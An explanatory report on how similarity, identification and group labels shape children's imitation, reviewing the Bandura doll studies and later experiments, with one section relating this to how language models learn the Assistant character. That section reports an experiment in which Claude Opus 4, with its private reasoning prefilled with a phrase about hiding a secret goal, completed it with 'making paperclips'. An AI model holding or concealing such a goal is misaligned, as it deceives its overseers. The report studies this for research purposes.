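# Similarity and identification with media characters in human social learning, and possible counterparts in language models

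## Observational learning, similarity and identification: the basic ideas

Observational learning means learning a behaviour by watching or reading about someone else doing it. Children learn much of their language and manners this way, and adults learn from colleagues, instruction manuals, films and novels. The psychologist Albert Bandura gave the best-known account of it in the 1960s and 1970s, based partly on experiments in which children watched an adult attack an inflatable doll. Psychologists and media researchers have since asked why people learn more from some examples than from others. One suggested reason is similarity, since people may copy more from someone of their own sex, age or background. Another is identification, in which a viewer or reader imagines being a character and may then adopt that character's behaviour. Recently, researchers have asked a version of the same question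 about AI language models, which learn from text full of characters.

Psychologists call a person whose behaviour others observe a "model". Because this report also discusses language models, it uses "demonstrator" instead, for both real people and fictional characters.

### Four steps from watching to doing

Before Bandura, the leading account held that people learn to imitate a behaviour only by performing it and being rewarded for it. Neal Miller and John Dollard argued for this in 1941, using experiments in which observers were rewarded for going to the same one of two boxes as a demonstrator. In *Social Learning Theory*, Bandura (1971) objected that the demonstrator merely showed children where to go, which a light on the correct box could have done as well. The reward account also had trouble explaining why people often reproduce a behaviour weeks after seeing it, even though they neither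 performed it nor received a reward at the time. Bandura's alternative divides observational learning into four processes: attention, retention, reproduction and motivation. Similarity between observer and demonstrator could affect any of these processes, though in different ways.

Attention comes first, because people can't learn from what they don't notice. They watch demonstrators who are attractive or whose behaviour looks useful, and they most often see the people they spend time with. Bandura gives the example that a member of a delinquent gang has far more chance to learn aggression than a member of a Quaker group. *Social Cognitive Theory and Mass Media Effects*, a review chapter by Pajares, Prestin and colleagues, includes similarity among the features of a demonstrator that draw attention. People also tend to keep company with people like themselves, so they would copy similar people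 more often even if they had no preference for them. Attention may be less of an obstacle on a screen. Bandura described an experiment in which children watched filmed actions in a darkened room, and those who expected a reward for accurate imitation learned no more than those who expected nothing. If an experimenter has already secured the children's attention, a demonstrator's similarity to them presumably adds little at this step.

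The observer then has to remember what happened. Bandura thought that people store behaviour as both images and words, but rely mainly on the words. Someone who has watched another person walk through a maze will remember the route better as a series of right and left turns than as a picture. Mental rehearsal also helps. He gave similarity no direct part in retention, but it could have an indirect effect through rehearsal. People rehearse more carefully what they expect to be useful, and they may expect something to be more useful if it worked for a person in their own position.

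Reproduction means turning the memory into action, and it depends on the observer's body and existing skills. A young child may know from observation how to drive a car but be too short to work the controls. Actual similarity to the person observed matters here, regardless of the observer's feelings. A girl with a climber's reach can copy a move that a shorter girl cannot, even if only the shorter girl adores the climber.

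That leaves motivation, for which Bandura (2001), in *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication*, a later statement of the theory, names three sources: the outcomes people get for themselves, the outcomes they see others get, and their own approval or disapproval of what they do. On his account, another person's success encourages observers only through further judgements about whether they can do the same thing, whether it turns out well, and whether it would turn out the same way for them. Similarity to the other person bears most obviously on the first and last of these judgements. A beginning climber, for example, learns much more about what would happen to a beginner from another beginner's success than from an Olympic climber's.

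Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a particular behaviour. Watching a similar person succeed can raise an observer's self-efficacy, which Pajares and colleagues sum up as "If they can do it, so can I", and watching a similar person fail can lower it. Pajares and colleagues add that similarity matters most to people who are unsure of their own ability, for instance because the task is new to them.

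Likeness has its clearest role at the last step of the theory, and Bandura treated the general point as established. He noted that advertisers act on it when they show ordinary people achieving wonders with a product. It is less certain how well the theory applies to films and television. Pajares and colleagues complain that media researchers cite it constantly but seldom test all of its parts together, and the tests they describe have conflicting results. In one, teenage dramas that showed bad consequences of premarital sex made viewers' attitudes to it more negative, as the theory predicts, but dramas that showed good consequences did not make attitudes more positive. In another, viewers became more inclined to copy the risky behaviour of a character they liked and identified with, even when the character was punished for it. The researchers attributed this to audiences expecting things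 to turn out well for a likeable character and so discounting the punishment.

### Learning a behaviour and performing it

Bandura's four steps imply that people can learn a behaviour and never show it. The standard demonstration is his 1965 experiment, described in *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso. Children saw an adult behave aggressively towards the doll and then be rewarded, be punished, or meet no consequence. When left to play, the children who had seen the punishment imitated the adult less than the others did. The experimenter then offered every child stickers and juice for each of the adult's actions they could reproduce, and the difference disappeared. All three groups had learned the same amount, and the punishment had affected only what the children were willing to do.

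Researchers can also measure what people have learned without having them perform it. Bandura pointed out that an experimenter has to run a rat through a maze to find out whether it has learned the maze, whereas a person can describe the route.

The difference between learning a behaviour and performing it matters for every claim about similarity. If girls imitate a woman more than a man, they may have watched her more closely and remembered more of what she did, or they may have learned just as much from the man but decided that his behaviour was not for them. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations if they record only what the girls do afterwards, but they might be able to if they also ask the girls to show or describe everything they saw.

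People can also learn a general style or standard from others, rather than a particular act. Bandura (1971) described studies in which a demonstrator made up sentences using a grammatical rule and children then made up their own from different nouns. The children's sentences shifted towards the demonstrator's style, although they had no words to copy. He reported similar shifts in how children judged moral questions and in how willing they were to wait for a reward. Observers also tend to combine pieces from several people rather than take everything from one, which is one reason siblings with the same parents can turn out so differently.

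Bandura held that the basic process is the same whether the behaviour reaches the observer through words, pictures or live action, though some of these hold attention better than others. A theory based on studies of children in a playroom can therefore extend to novels and films. In stories, the audience may also respond to the demonstrator as a character, in several ways that are easy to confuse.

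### Kinds of response to a character

Suppose Ruth, who is twelve, watches a film about Olga, a climber in her thirties who attempts a dangerous rock face alone. Both are female, and both grew up in a flat town far from any mountain. These are actual similarities, which exist whether or not Ruth notices them. Żerebecki, Opree and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perceived Similarity*, borrow a distinction from social psychology between surface-level similarity, which covers mostly visible attributes such as sex, age and ethnic background, and deep-level similarity, which covers personality, attitudes and experiences. Ruth and Olga's shared sex is a surface-level similarity, and their experience of growing up in a flat town is a deep-level one. They differ in age and in nearly everything about their daily lives.

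Perceived similarity is Ruth's own sense that Olga is like her. Sharing a sex may or may not produce it. Ruth might find a grown woman who sleeps on ledges entirely foreign, and feel closer to a shy boy in some other film. Or she might feel an immediate kinship with Olga because they both lose their tempers when people watch them fail. Researchers usually measure perceived similarity with a questionnaire, and the wording can affect the answers. Żerebecki and colleagues report that in earlier interviews hardly any young viewers could say clearly whether they felt similar to their favourite characters, though they did recognise particular traits, opinions and situations from their own lives. A viewer who is unsure whether Olga is like her might still say yes if asked whether they share a temper.

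Liking is simpler. Ruth may enjoy Olga's company on screen because Olga is brave and funny, without feeling that they have anything in common.

Identification is a separate concept, which Cohen and Tal-Or define in *Antecedents of identification* as taking on a character's emotions, perspective and goals. When Olga's foot slips and Ruth feels the drop beneath her and badly wants to reach the next hold, Ruth is identifying with Olga. If the film shows the audience a storm that Olga has not yet seen, and Ruth is afraid for her, Ruth is also strongly involved, but as a spectator, since Olga is calm. Identification in this sense comes and goes during a film, and it need not leave Ruth with any desire to climb.

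If Ruth comes out wanting to be like Olga, or to do what Olga does, that is wishful identification. It concerns Ruth's real life and can last for years. It can also arise without the other kind of identification, and a poster and a list of Olga's summits might be enough. Wanting to be like someone usually implies that you aren't like them yet, so viewers may well identify wishfully with characters who are less similar to them in the respects that matter.

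Finally, Ruth may treat Olga as somebody she knows. If she mutters a warning at the screen, she is having a parasocial interaction, a momentary response that resembles dealing with a real person. If the film becomes a series and Ruth comes to think of Olga as a friend, the bond is a parasocial relationship. It is one-sided, because Olga cannot know that Ruth exists. It also differs from identification, because Ruth responds to Olga as another person rather than taking Olga's perspective.

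Researchers do not always distinguish similarity from identification. Pajares and colleagues, for instance, describe identification as the extent to which a person relates to a demonstrator and perceives the demonstrator as similar. A finding that similarity goes with identification is then partly true by definition. We learn something about people from such a finding only if the two are defined and measured separately.

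### Random assignment and effect size

Suppose a survey finds that girls who feel similar to Olga are more likely to take up climbing. The feeling might be the cause, or girls who already liked heights might be more likely both to feel similar to Olga and to start climbing, even without the film. Random assignment deals with this problem. Researchers decide by chance who sees which version of a film, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. If the groups differ at the end by more than luck would explain, the difference between the versions is probably the cause.

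For example, in *Peer-Model Attributes and Children's Achievement Behaviors*, Schunk, Hanson and Cox (1987) randomly assigned 80 children who were behind in mathematics to watch videotapes of another child learning fractions. In some tapes the child made no mistakes and sounded confident throughout. In others the child began hesitantly, got answers wrong, said things like "I'm not very good at these", and gradually improved. Half of the tapes showed a boy and half showed a girl. All of the children then had the same six days of training. Those who had watched the struggling child later solved an average of 13.8 problems out of 31, compared with 8.6 for those who had watched the child who made no mistakes. The sex of the child on screen made no detectable difference.

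The researchers also asked the children, straight after the tape, how they compared with the child in it. The scale ran from 10 ("I'm not as good") through the middle ("we're the same") to 100 ("I'm much better"). The average was 57.8 after the struggling child and 38.0 after the flawless one. To judge whether a gap of about 20 points is large, one has to know how much children's answers vary anyway. The effect size d expresses this by dividing the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of scores within a group:

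d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

The spread here was about 24.5 points, so d is roughly 0.8. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means the average member of the higher group scores above about 79% of the lower group. With a d of 0.2, the figure is only 58%, and the two groups overlap almost entirely. Because d has no units, researchers can also use it to compare studies that used different scales.

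The children may have learned more for reasons other than feeling similar to the struggling child. Chance decided only which tape each child saw, and the tapes differed in other ways. When the struggling child went wrong, the teacher gave a hint, so that tape may simply have taught more about fractions. The experiment therefore cannot establish that perceived similarity was a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces its effect. Much research on similarity and identification has the same problem, because experimenters cannot directly assign people's feelings about a character.

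Sometimes researchers cannot even choose who sees a story. *Stories in Action* (Walsh, Vaida and colleagues, 2023), a review of how stories influence people, describes work on Brazilian soap operas whose female characters mostly had no children. The network that broadcast them reached different parts of the country at different times, and economists used those differences as a substitute for random assignment. They estimated that the programmes lowered the fertility rate by about 7%. Walsh and colleagues caution that the cause is hard to establish in such cases. Even if the estimate is right, it does not show whether viewers identified with the characters, wanted to be like them, or just came to think of small families as normal.

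### Language models and the Assistant

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of writing, adjusting the program so that its predictions improve. That writing includes novels, speeches and arguments on web forums, and predicting it well requires some representation of what the people in it want and believe. Developers then post-train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", making helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the Assistant is best understood as a character whose words the language model produces, distinct from the model itself. On their account, post-training refines this character out of material from pretraining, which includes real and fictional AI systems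 as well as human beings. In one example, they began the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". This is a stock goal of runaway machines in writing about AI, and they think it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged it. The human findings are relevant here because the training text contains characters that share the Assistant's label, "AI", much as Olga and Ruth are both female, and the label might make the Assistant more likely to take on what those characters do. However, a shared label is an actual similarity, and it does not by itself imply that a language model has anything like Ruth's feeling of being like Olga, or her wish to become a climber.

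## Do children imitate adults of their own sex?

Sex is an obvious similarity to test, because children can see it and an experimenter can vary it by employing a man and a woman. *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models* (Bandura, Ross and Ross, 1961) reports the first of the doll experiments, which used both a male and a female model. Unlike in the 1965 experiment, nobody rewarded or punished the adult.

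### The 1961 doll experiment

The researchers studied 36 boys and 36 girls from Stanford University's nursery school, aged from three to almost six. Forty-eight of the children watched an adult, who was aggressive for half of them and quiet for the other half. The researchers divided each half by the sex of the child and the sex of the adult, which made eight groups of six. The other 24 children, the control group, watched no adult. Because some children are more aggressive than others, the experimenter and a teacher first rated how aggressive each child usually was. The researchers then sorted the children into threes with similar ratings and randomly assigned one child in each three to see an aggressive adult, one to see a quiet adult and one to join the control group.

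Each child sat in one corner of a room making pictures with stickers and potato prints. The adult sat in the opposite corner with a construction set, a mallet and a five-foot inflatable doll. The quiet adult worked on the construction set and ignored the doll. The aggressive adult did the same for about a minute, then sat on the doll and punched its nose, hit it on the head with the mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it around the room, saying things like "Sock him in the nose". Children often punch dolls like this without any example, so the researchers chose acts that a child would be unlikely to think of alone.

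After ten minutes the experimenter took the child to a different part of the school and offered some attractive toys, then took them away so that every child would be slightly annoyed. The child then spent 20 minutes in a room with a smaller doll, a mallet and dart guns, as well as crayons, a tea set and toy animals. Observers behind a one-way mirror recorded what the child did in each five-second interval.

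The children clearly learned from the aggressive adults. All but two of the 24 who had seen one performed some of the unusual acts, while about 70% of the children in the other conditions copied none. The researchers had expected children to copy an adult of their own sex more, because parents reward boys for acting like men and girls for acting like women. They had also expected boys to copy aggression more than girls did, especially from the man, because people regard aggression as masculine. The first prediction is based on past rewards and doesn't require a child to feel similar to the adult.

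These are the average scores of the children who watched an aggressive adult:

| Behaviour | Girls who saw the woman | Girls who saw the man | Boys who saw the woman | Boys who saw the man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied physical aggression | 5.5 | 7.2 | 12.4 | 25.8 |
| Copied verbal aggression | 13.7 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 12.7 |
| Hitting other objects with the mallet | 17.2 | 18.7 | 15.5 | 28.8 |
| Punching the doll | 6.3 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.9 |
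| Other aggression the adult had not shown | 21.3 | 8.4 | 16.2 | 36.7 |
| Aggressive play with guns | 1.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 15.9 |

If children copy adults of their own sex, boys should score higher after seeing the man and girls after seeing the woman. Boys scored higher after seeing the man on every measure except punching the doll. Girls scored higher after seeing the woman on only two of the six measures, copied verbal aggression and other aggression.

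With six children in each group, many of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers checked some of them with a t test, which divides the difference between two averages by a measure of how much that difference would vary by chance. Four differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce differences that large less than 5% of the time. All four were between boys and girls who had watched the same man. The boys showed more copied physical aggression (t = 2.07), more copied verbal aggression (t = 2.51), more of the other aggression (t = 3.15) and more gun play (t = 2.12). Among children who had watched the woman, girls scored higher than boys on verbal and other aggression, but not significantly.

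Even the four significant results are fragile. In groups this small, t has to exceed 2.23 to be significant in a two-sided test. The values of 2.07 and 2.12 are significant only in a one-sided test, which Bandura and colleagues evidently used because they had predicted that boys would score higher. They also acknowledged that comparing many subgroups tends to pick out chance differences.

A larger problem is that these tests compare boys with girls, when the question is whether a child copies one adult more than another. Among children in the control group, who had seen no adult model, boys scored 14.3 for gun play and girls scored 3.7. That gap of 10.6 is almost as large as the gap of 11.4 among the children who had seen the aggressive man, so the gun play result is very weak evidence about whom children copy.

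Copied verbal aggression is better evidence because children in the control group hardly ever used the adult's phrases, and boys and girls who saw an aggressive adult did not differ overall in how often they repeated them. Boys repeated the man's phrases about three times as often as the woman's, and girls repeated the woman's about seven times as often as the man's. Same-sex copying should produce this pattern, but the evidence comes from 24 children and only one adult of each sex.

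### Was it the adult's sex or the behaviour?

Both boys and girls, however, copied the man's physical aggression more than the woman's, though the difference was slight for girls. Bandura and colleagues suggested that the effect of an adult's sex depends on how strongly people associate the behaviour with men or women. On this account, the children saw hitting as a man's activity, so the man was the more suitable example for both boys and girls. Verbal aggression was less clearly associated with either sex, so children were freer to follow the adult of their own sex.

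The children's remarks support this. Some boys disapproved of the woman's behaviour. One said that "Ladies are supposed to act like ladies", and another child complained that she was "just acting like a man". Both boys and girls admired the man for the same acts. A boy called him "a good socker" and wanted to sock like him, and a girl called him "a good fighter like Daddy". The children were evidently judging whether the behaviour suited the person doing it. A boy who copied only the man may therefore have done so because the man was male like him, or because the behaviour was proper for men. An experiment that uses a behaviour already associated with one sex can't easily separate these reasons.

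The man may also have had more influence. Children who had watched him play quietly were less aggressive afterwards than the control group on several measures, while children who had watched the woman play quietly did not differ from the control group on any of them. Judy Rosenblith, who in 1959 had also found men more effective than women at influencing children, suggested that children see few men at school and so value a man's attention more. The difference could also have been due to something about this particular man, which the researchers said they could not rule out because they had only one adult of each sex. He also scored all 72 children's play. A second observer scored half of the sessions and agreed with him closely, but both observers could usually tell from the unusual acts which children had seen an aggressive adult.

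In 1963 the same researchers tested 96 children, using live adults, filmed adults and a film of a person dressed as a cartoon cat. Children copied filmed aggression about as readily as live aggression, so the study became important in arguments about television. Boys were again more aggressive than girls. Children played more aggressively with toy guns if they had watched a man rather than a woman, although none of the adults had used a gun. The man again seems to have had more influence on aggressive play in general, so this is not good evidence that children prefer to copy their own sex.

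### The sceptics and the reply

Eleanor Maccoby and Carol Jacklin reviewed the research in their 1974 book *The Psychology of Sex Differences* and concluded that it did not support a general tendency for children to imitate their own sex. This was a problem for social learning theory, which explained much of the difference between boys' and girls' behaviour by imitation. If a girl copies her father as readily as her mother, imitation alone won't make her behave more like her mother than her father.

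Some later experiments with a single demonstrator also suggest that the effect is limited. In the fractions experiment by Schunk, Hanson and Cox, it made no detectable difference whether children watched a boy or a girl. In Minami's *Effects of Model's Sex on Imitative Behavior in Kindergarten Children*, children watched a demonstrator of their own or the other sex behave in a neutral, sex-appropriate or sex-inappropriate way. The difference Minami reported was for sex-inappropriate behaviour, which children copied more from someone of their own sex. Perhaps the demonstrator's sex matters here because a boy who sees another male do something supposedly for girls learns that boys may do it too.

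David Perry and Kay Bussey's 1979 reply to Maccoby and Jacklin centred on information of this kind, and Bussey and Perry (1982) restate the argument in *Same-Sex Imitation*. They first point out that in most of the experiments Maccoby and Jacklin relied on, each child saw either a male or a female, but not both. A girl who sees only one man, doing one thing, has little reason to think his sex is relevant, and is likely to copy him because he is her only example. When researchers compare girls who saw only a man with girls who saw only a woman, they find a lot of imitation in both groups and little difference between them.

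Outside the laboratory, children see many people of both sexes, and Perry and Bussey thought that children learn by comparing what males and females do. If a child notices that 80% of the males around them do something in a given situation but only 5% of the females do, the child remembers it as something males do. Children also learn that other people tend to treat them as they treat others of the same sex. A boy can therefore expect that what works for most boys and men will work for him, so he is more likely to do the things he has classed as masculine. A girl can reason the same way about girls and women.

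On this account, whether children copy an adult of their own sex depends partly on how typical of that sex they think the adult's behaviour is. Suppose a boy has an uncle who knits, but has otherwise seen only women knit. The boy has plenty of evidence that knitting is something women do, and one exception won't change his mind. He should be less inclined to copy his uncle's knitting than the uncle's sex alone would suggest, and he might even come to see his uncle as a poor guide to what males do in other matters. Perry and Bussey's own experiments in 1979 fitted this prediction, as children preferred to copy a demonstrator of their own sex when they knew that this person usually behaved in a way typical of that sex.

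The reply is good because it explains both the weak results with a single demonstrator and why boys and girls pick up different habits. It also changes the role of similarity, since the child needs to know which group they belong to and what its members usually do, but doesn't need to feel similar to the individual on the screen. An adult might give children the same information much faster by telling them that a toy is for boys.

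### Following one's own sex and avoiding the other

A boy who copies boys rather than girls could be trying to be like boys or trying not to be like girls. Bussey and Perry designed their 1982 experiment to separate these motives. They tested 24 boys and 24 girls in Brisbane, who were almost nine on average. The demonstrators were four boys and four girls of about eleven or twelve, so the experiment tested imitation of older children, not adults.

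Half of the children watched a video in which the eight demonstrators gave their opinions of 18 objects, which came in groups of three similar things, such as orange, pineapple and grapefruit juice. The experimenter asked only four demonstrators about each object, and all four gave the same opinion. In each group of three, four boys gave their opinion of one object, four girls of another, and two boys and two girls of the third. Boys and girls never gave opposing opinions of the same object, because a boy who chose something the boys liked and the girls disliked could have been either agreeing with the boys or disagreeing with the girls, and the researchers wanted to find out which.

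The researchers made several versions of the video so that each object was the boys' item in some, the girls' item in others and the mixed item in the rest. Orange juice also had no existing association with either sex. This avoids the problem with aggression in the doll experiment, because only the opinions the children had just heard made an object masculine.

The children then saw the objects in pairs and chose between them. Where the demonstrators had disliked both objects, the children chose the one they liked least, and the researchers counted a matching dislike as copying. There were six choices of each kind. The published scores are differences between the two options, but they are easier to understand as the average number of times out of six that the children who had watched the video chose the item named first:

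| Choice | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Boys' item over girls' item | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Boys' item over mixed item | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Girls' item over mixed item | 0.4 | 4.4 |

The other half of the children faced the same choices without seeing the video. They chose each kind of item about three times out of six, as expected by chance.

When the boys' choices were compared directly with the girls', children of both sexes strongly followed their own sex. Boys who had watched the video differed from boys who had not by about two standard deviations (d ≈ 2.1), and the difference for girls was nearly as large (d ≈ 1.9). These are very large effects, but the experiment made them easier to produce, because the children had little reason to prefer one juice to another and the opinions in the video differed mainly in whether boys or girls had given them. In ordinary life children have tastes of their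 own and see people who differ in many ways, so the effect would probably be smaller.

The choices involving mixed items show that boys avoided what girls had chosen, while girls showed no sign of avoiding what boys had chosen. The two sexes were about equally keen to follow their own, since boys preferred the boys' item to the mixed item about as much as girls preferred the girls' item to the mixed item. But boys almost never chose the girls' item over the mixed one, while girls chose the boys' item over the mixed one about half the time.

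Two boys and two girls had endorsed each mixed item. A boy who picked it over the girls' item could just have been following the two boys, but this does not explain why girls did not similarly follow the two girls and pick it over the boys' item. Bussey and Perry suggest that sex roles are more restrictive for boys, and that adults often define a boy's role by what he should not do. They also concede that the boys may have put girls' choices last without actively rejecting them.

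The children then had to recall which demonstrators had endorsed each object, with a small prize for correct answers. They remembered almost all the endorsements, and they remembered the other sex's choices just as well as their own sex's. In terms of Bandura's four steps, the demonstrators' sex affected the children's motivation but not their attention or memory, at least for a short video and a simple choice. Punishment had a similar effect in the 1965 doll experiment.

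### Gender constancy and power

Perry and Bussey's account requires children to know their own sex, but psychologists disagreed about how much more they have to understand. Many three-year-olds lack gender constancy, the understanding that a person's sex stays the same over time and doesn't change with clothes, hair or activities. They may think that a boy who puts on a dress becomes a girl. According to cognitive-developmental theory, children have no reason to prefer examples of their own sex until they realise that their sex is permanent. Social learning theorists expected the preference earlier, because parents, other children and the media teach children what boys and girls do long before they grasp that sex is permanent.

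Bussey and Bandura tested these predictions in *Influence of gender constancy and social power on sex-linked modeling* (1984), with two experiments on a total of 68 children, aged from about two and a half to almost six. Even the children with a less developed understanding of gender copied their own sex more than the other, which counts against the claim that gender constancy has to come before same-sex imitation. Children with more gender constancy copied both males and females more. Constancy therefore seems to go with better imitation in general, perhaps because older children pay closer attention and remember more.

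Bussey and Bandura's second experiment tested whether power affects which sex children copy. Men and women again behaved differently, but one sex now controlled the activities and the rewards. Boys copied women who had this power, but girls did not switch to copying powerful men. This is surprising because in the Brisbane experiment it was boys who avoided the other sex's choices. Bussey and Bandura had not expected it either. They suggested that boys' upbringing makes power especially attractive to them, but they proposed this after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test. The result does show that boys' reluctance to copy females depends on the circumstances, and that they may copy females who control something they want.

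### One example and many

The evidence that children copy their own sex is much stronger when they see males and females behave differently than when they see one person. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to compare directly. The doll experiment used one adult, a behaviour associated with men and a long period of free play, whereas the Brisbane experiment used eight children, unfamiliar preferences and a series of forced choices. A better test would keep the behaviour and the measure the same and vary only how many people the children saw and whether they saw both sexes.

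An experiment with toddlers suggests that having several demonstrators may not be enough to produce same-sex imitation. Hanna (1995), in *Preferential same-sex imitation by toddlers*, showed 96 children aged 18 or 24 months a video of either three boys or three girls doing things with objects. Hanna reported an effect of the demonstrators' sex only for the 18-month-old boys, who copied more after watching boys. Children that young are very unlikely to have gender constancy, so the result agrees with Bussey and Bandura's. But the effect oddly appeared in boys of 18 months and not in boys of 24 months, and one positive result among four groups could be chance.

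The effect in these boys also depended on the object. They copied boys more than girls with a hammer or a collapsible cup, but girls more than boys with a doll. The doll result is hard to reconcile with Minami's finding that kindergarten children copied sex-inappropriate behaviour more from their own sex. Both results make it unlikely that children have a fixed preference for anyone who shares their sex. Perry and Bussey's account would also predict a weak effect in Hanna's toddlers, because a child who sees three boys and no girls use a hammer cannot tell from the video whether boys in particular use hammers or everyone does.

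## Group labels as a cue for whom and what to copy

Experiments on same-sex imitation cannot show what the label "boy" contributes by itself, because boys also have similar bodies, wear similar clothes and get similar treatment from adults. To isolate the label's effect, researchers need groups whose members share only the label.

In a 1971 study, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues asked teenage boys which of two abstract painters they preferred, then told each boy that he belonged to the group that liked one painter or the other. They had actually assigned the boys at random. Each boy then divided money between other boys, whom he knew only by number and group, and he could not give any to himself. The boys gave more to their own group, and would even accept a smaller sum for it if that left the other group further behind. Psychologists call this method the minimal-group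 procedure, and Tajfel later developed social identity theory from such results.

The procedure shows that an arbitrary label can change whom people favour. But people can favour someone without copying them, so the effect of labels on copying needs separate experiments.

### "This toy is for boys"

Masters and colleagues (1979) found that labeling a toy as for boys or for girls mattered more than the sex of the person playing with it. Robinson (1983), in *The Effects of Sex-Typed Labeling in Conjunction with Sex-Typed Modeling*, ran a similar experiment with 144 children aged three and four. Each child saw photographs of two equally attractive toys, such as a yellow and a black sports car for boys or a blonde and a brunette doll for girls. The experimenter said that one toy was for boys and the other for girls, and asked the child to repeat which was which. The child then watched a 35-second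 video of a boy or a girl playing with one of the toys, and pointed to the toy they would like best. Some children heard no labels, and some saw a video of a dog instead of a child.

The table shows how many children chose the toy in the video, with 16 children in each group:

| Child in the video | Toy labelled for the viewer's own sex | No label | Toy labelled for the other sex |
|---|---|---|---|
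| Same sex as the viewer | 94% | 63% | 13% |
| Other sex | 88% | 63% | 19% |

The labels strongly affected which toy children chose, but the sex of the child in the video made no detectable difference, with or without labels. The labels worked just as well when children watched the dog instead of a child, with 30 of 32 choosing the toy labelled for their own sex. Robinson found much the same with balloons, which children do not associate with either sex.

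Robinson adopts Masters and colleagues' explanation that one child's behaviour is weak evidence about a whole sex, whereas a label gives that information directly. Perry and Bussey's account of single demonstrators is similar.

However, the experiment favoured following the label, because the two cars were almost the same and a boy gave up nothing by doing so. He had also just repeated the label aloud to the adult who was asking him to choose. In 1995 Carol Martin and colleagues used unfamiliar toys that differed in attractiveness, and children who remembered the labels were still more interested in toys labelled for their own sex. In *Pink Gives Girls Permission*, Weisgram and colleagues (2014) gave 42 children new objects that varied in label and colour, and found that both affected girls' interest. Labels can also affect performance. Robinson describes a 1974 experiment by Montemayor in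 which children aged six to eight did best at a game when an adult had labelled it as appropriate for their sex, and worst when the label was for the other sex.

### Categories that nobody mentions

Adults don't usually say which group a person belongs to, so Shutts, Banaji and Spelke (2010), in *Social categories guide young children's preferences for novel objects*, tested which categories three-year-olds use when nobody names them. In their first experiment, 32 white children from the Boston area saw photographs of two other children on a laptop. A recorded voice for one child said something like "My name is Mary. I love playing with spoodle", and a voice for the other praised a different unfamiliar object. The experimenter then asked the participant which object they would rather have. The photographs showed a boy and a girl in eight trials, and a black child and a white child in another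 eight. The experimenter never mentioned sex or race, and avoided words like "he" and "she".

The children chose the object that someone of their own sex liked in 69% of trials, when chance would give 50% (d = 0.91, the distance from chance divided by the standard deviation). They chose the object that someone of their own race liked in 56% of trials (d = 0.32), which was not significantly different from chance. A second experiment, with 32 other children, compared sex with age. These children chose the object liked by someone of their own sex in 66% of trials (d = 0.71), and the object liked by a child rather than an adult in 64% (d = 0.65).

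Race had some effect on choices of toys and clothing, but none on choices of food and games. Nearly all these children lived among white people, so the result may not hold for children elsewhere or for minority children. In a later review, *Young Children's Preferences* (2015), Shutts concludes that preferences based on sex appear earlier than those based on race. She suggests that race may affect children's preferences because they associate it with social status.

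The children seemed unaware of what had influenced them, or at least could not say what it was. When the experimenter asked why they had chosen an object that someone of their own sex liked, no child in the first experiment mentioned that person, and only three children in the second mentioned either person. Most gave no real answer or said that they liked the object. In Robinson's experiment, by contrast, "because that one is for boys" (or "for girls") was one of the two most common reasons. Naming a category evidently gives children a reason they can repeat, though they can use the category without being able to give a reason.

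### Arbitrary groups and persistence

Children have years of experience with sex and age categories, so these results still do not isolate the effect of the label. *Social Group Membership Increases STEM Engagement Among Preschoolers* (Master, Cheryan and Meltzoff, 2017) used a version of the minimal-group procedure with 141 children aged four to five. Each child did a number-matching game and a jigsaw puzzle. For one task, the child joined a group, for example the green group, put on a green T-shirt and sat at a green table under photographs of other children in green. The experimenter said that the green group did this game and that another group did other things. For the other task, the child wore a different colour and was "the yellow one", who did that game alone. The children could stop whenever they liked, within a ten-minute limit.

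The children worked for an average of 425 seconds as group members and 394 seconds as individuals. This difference was small (d = 0.14) and not statistically significant. Master and colleagues expected an effect only among children who liked their group, so they based their main analysis on the 127 who said they did. Among these children, the difference was 42 seconds, which was statistically significant but still small (d = 0.19).

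Dropping the other children is risky because the experimenter asked about the group after the task, and a child who didn't enjoy the group's game might have disliked the group for that reason. The published averages imply that the 14 dropped children had worked about a minute longer alone than in the group, so leaving them out was bound to increase the effect. The full sample did show small significant effects on how well children did and how good they thought they were (both d = 0.17).

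Two smaller experiments by Master and Walton in 2013 had found larger effects on persistence, with d around 0.5. Combining all three experiments gives d = 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.42. Belonging to an arbitrary group therefore probably makes children persist a little longer, but the true effect could be close to zero. The children saw the group's members only in photographs, never playing the game, so this is evidence that children take up what a group supposedly does, not that they imitate a particular person.

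### Copying people who speak the same language

Infants can tell whether someone speaks their language long before they can understand a label for the people who speak it. Buttelmann, Zmyj and colleagues (2013), in *Selective Imitation of In-Group Over Out-Group Members in 14-Month-Old Infants*, showed 66 infants a video of an adult telling a story in either the infants' language or a foreign one. The adult then performed an unfamiliar action. Infants copied the action more often if the adult had spoken their language.

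This result has held up only in part. Howard, Henderson and colleagues (2015), in *Infants' and young children's imitation of linguistic in-group and out-group informants*, tested 104 children with live or filmed demonstrations. The 19-month-olds preferred to copy the speaker of their own language on film but not in person. Perhaps infants will copy a friendly adult in the room whatever language the adult speaks, but rely more on language when a video gives them fewer other cues. If so, infants may be less selective in daily life than video studies suggest.

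Looks seem to matter less than language. *Tom Is Not More Likely to Imitate Lisa Than Ying* reports that children copied people of another race as readily as people of their own. It also describes earlier work in which five- and six-year-old Americans preferred to be friends with children who had their own regional accent. However, this preference in friends does not show that children copy or learn more from people who share their accent.

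### Norms, informants and belonging

These effects have three main explanations. A child may use a label to infer a norm, meaning what people like them usually do or are supposed to do. The child may also use it to identify a reliable informant, someone who knows what works or what the child would enjoy. Or the label may make the child want to belong, so that the child copies others to feel like one of them or to win their acceptance.

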